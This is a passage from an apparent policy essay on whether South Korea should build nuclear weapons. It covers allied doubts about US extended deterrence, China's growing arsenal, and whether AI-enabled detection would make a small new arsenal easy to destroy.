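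AI barely figures in this. The polls asked about nuclear weapons and took place before the American order of June 2026. Governments have mostly pointed to Russia, China, North Korea and doubts about President Trump. In *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Gasser (2025) lists rapid technological change among the pressures on the American guarantee, but she worries most that the United States will face two major nuclear opponents at once. China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and will probably have over 1,000 by 2030. Sohn (2026) likewise describes doubts about whether the United States has enough nuclear forces and whether it would use them.

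AI could still affect the value of a national nuclear arsenal. A new nuclear state would start with a handful of weapons, probably in a few places, which would be much easier to find and destroy than China's or Russia's. If Pimpale is right about what AI can do, South Korea could spend years building an arsenal that China could destroy within hours. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a small force could survive with good concealment and many decoys, but the American security guarantee would also remain about as doubtful as when de Gaulle questioned it.
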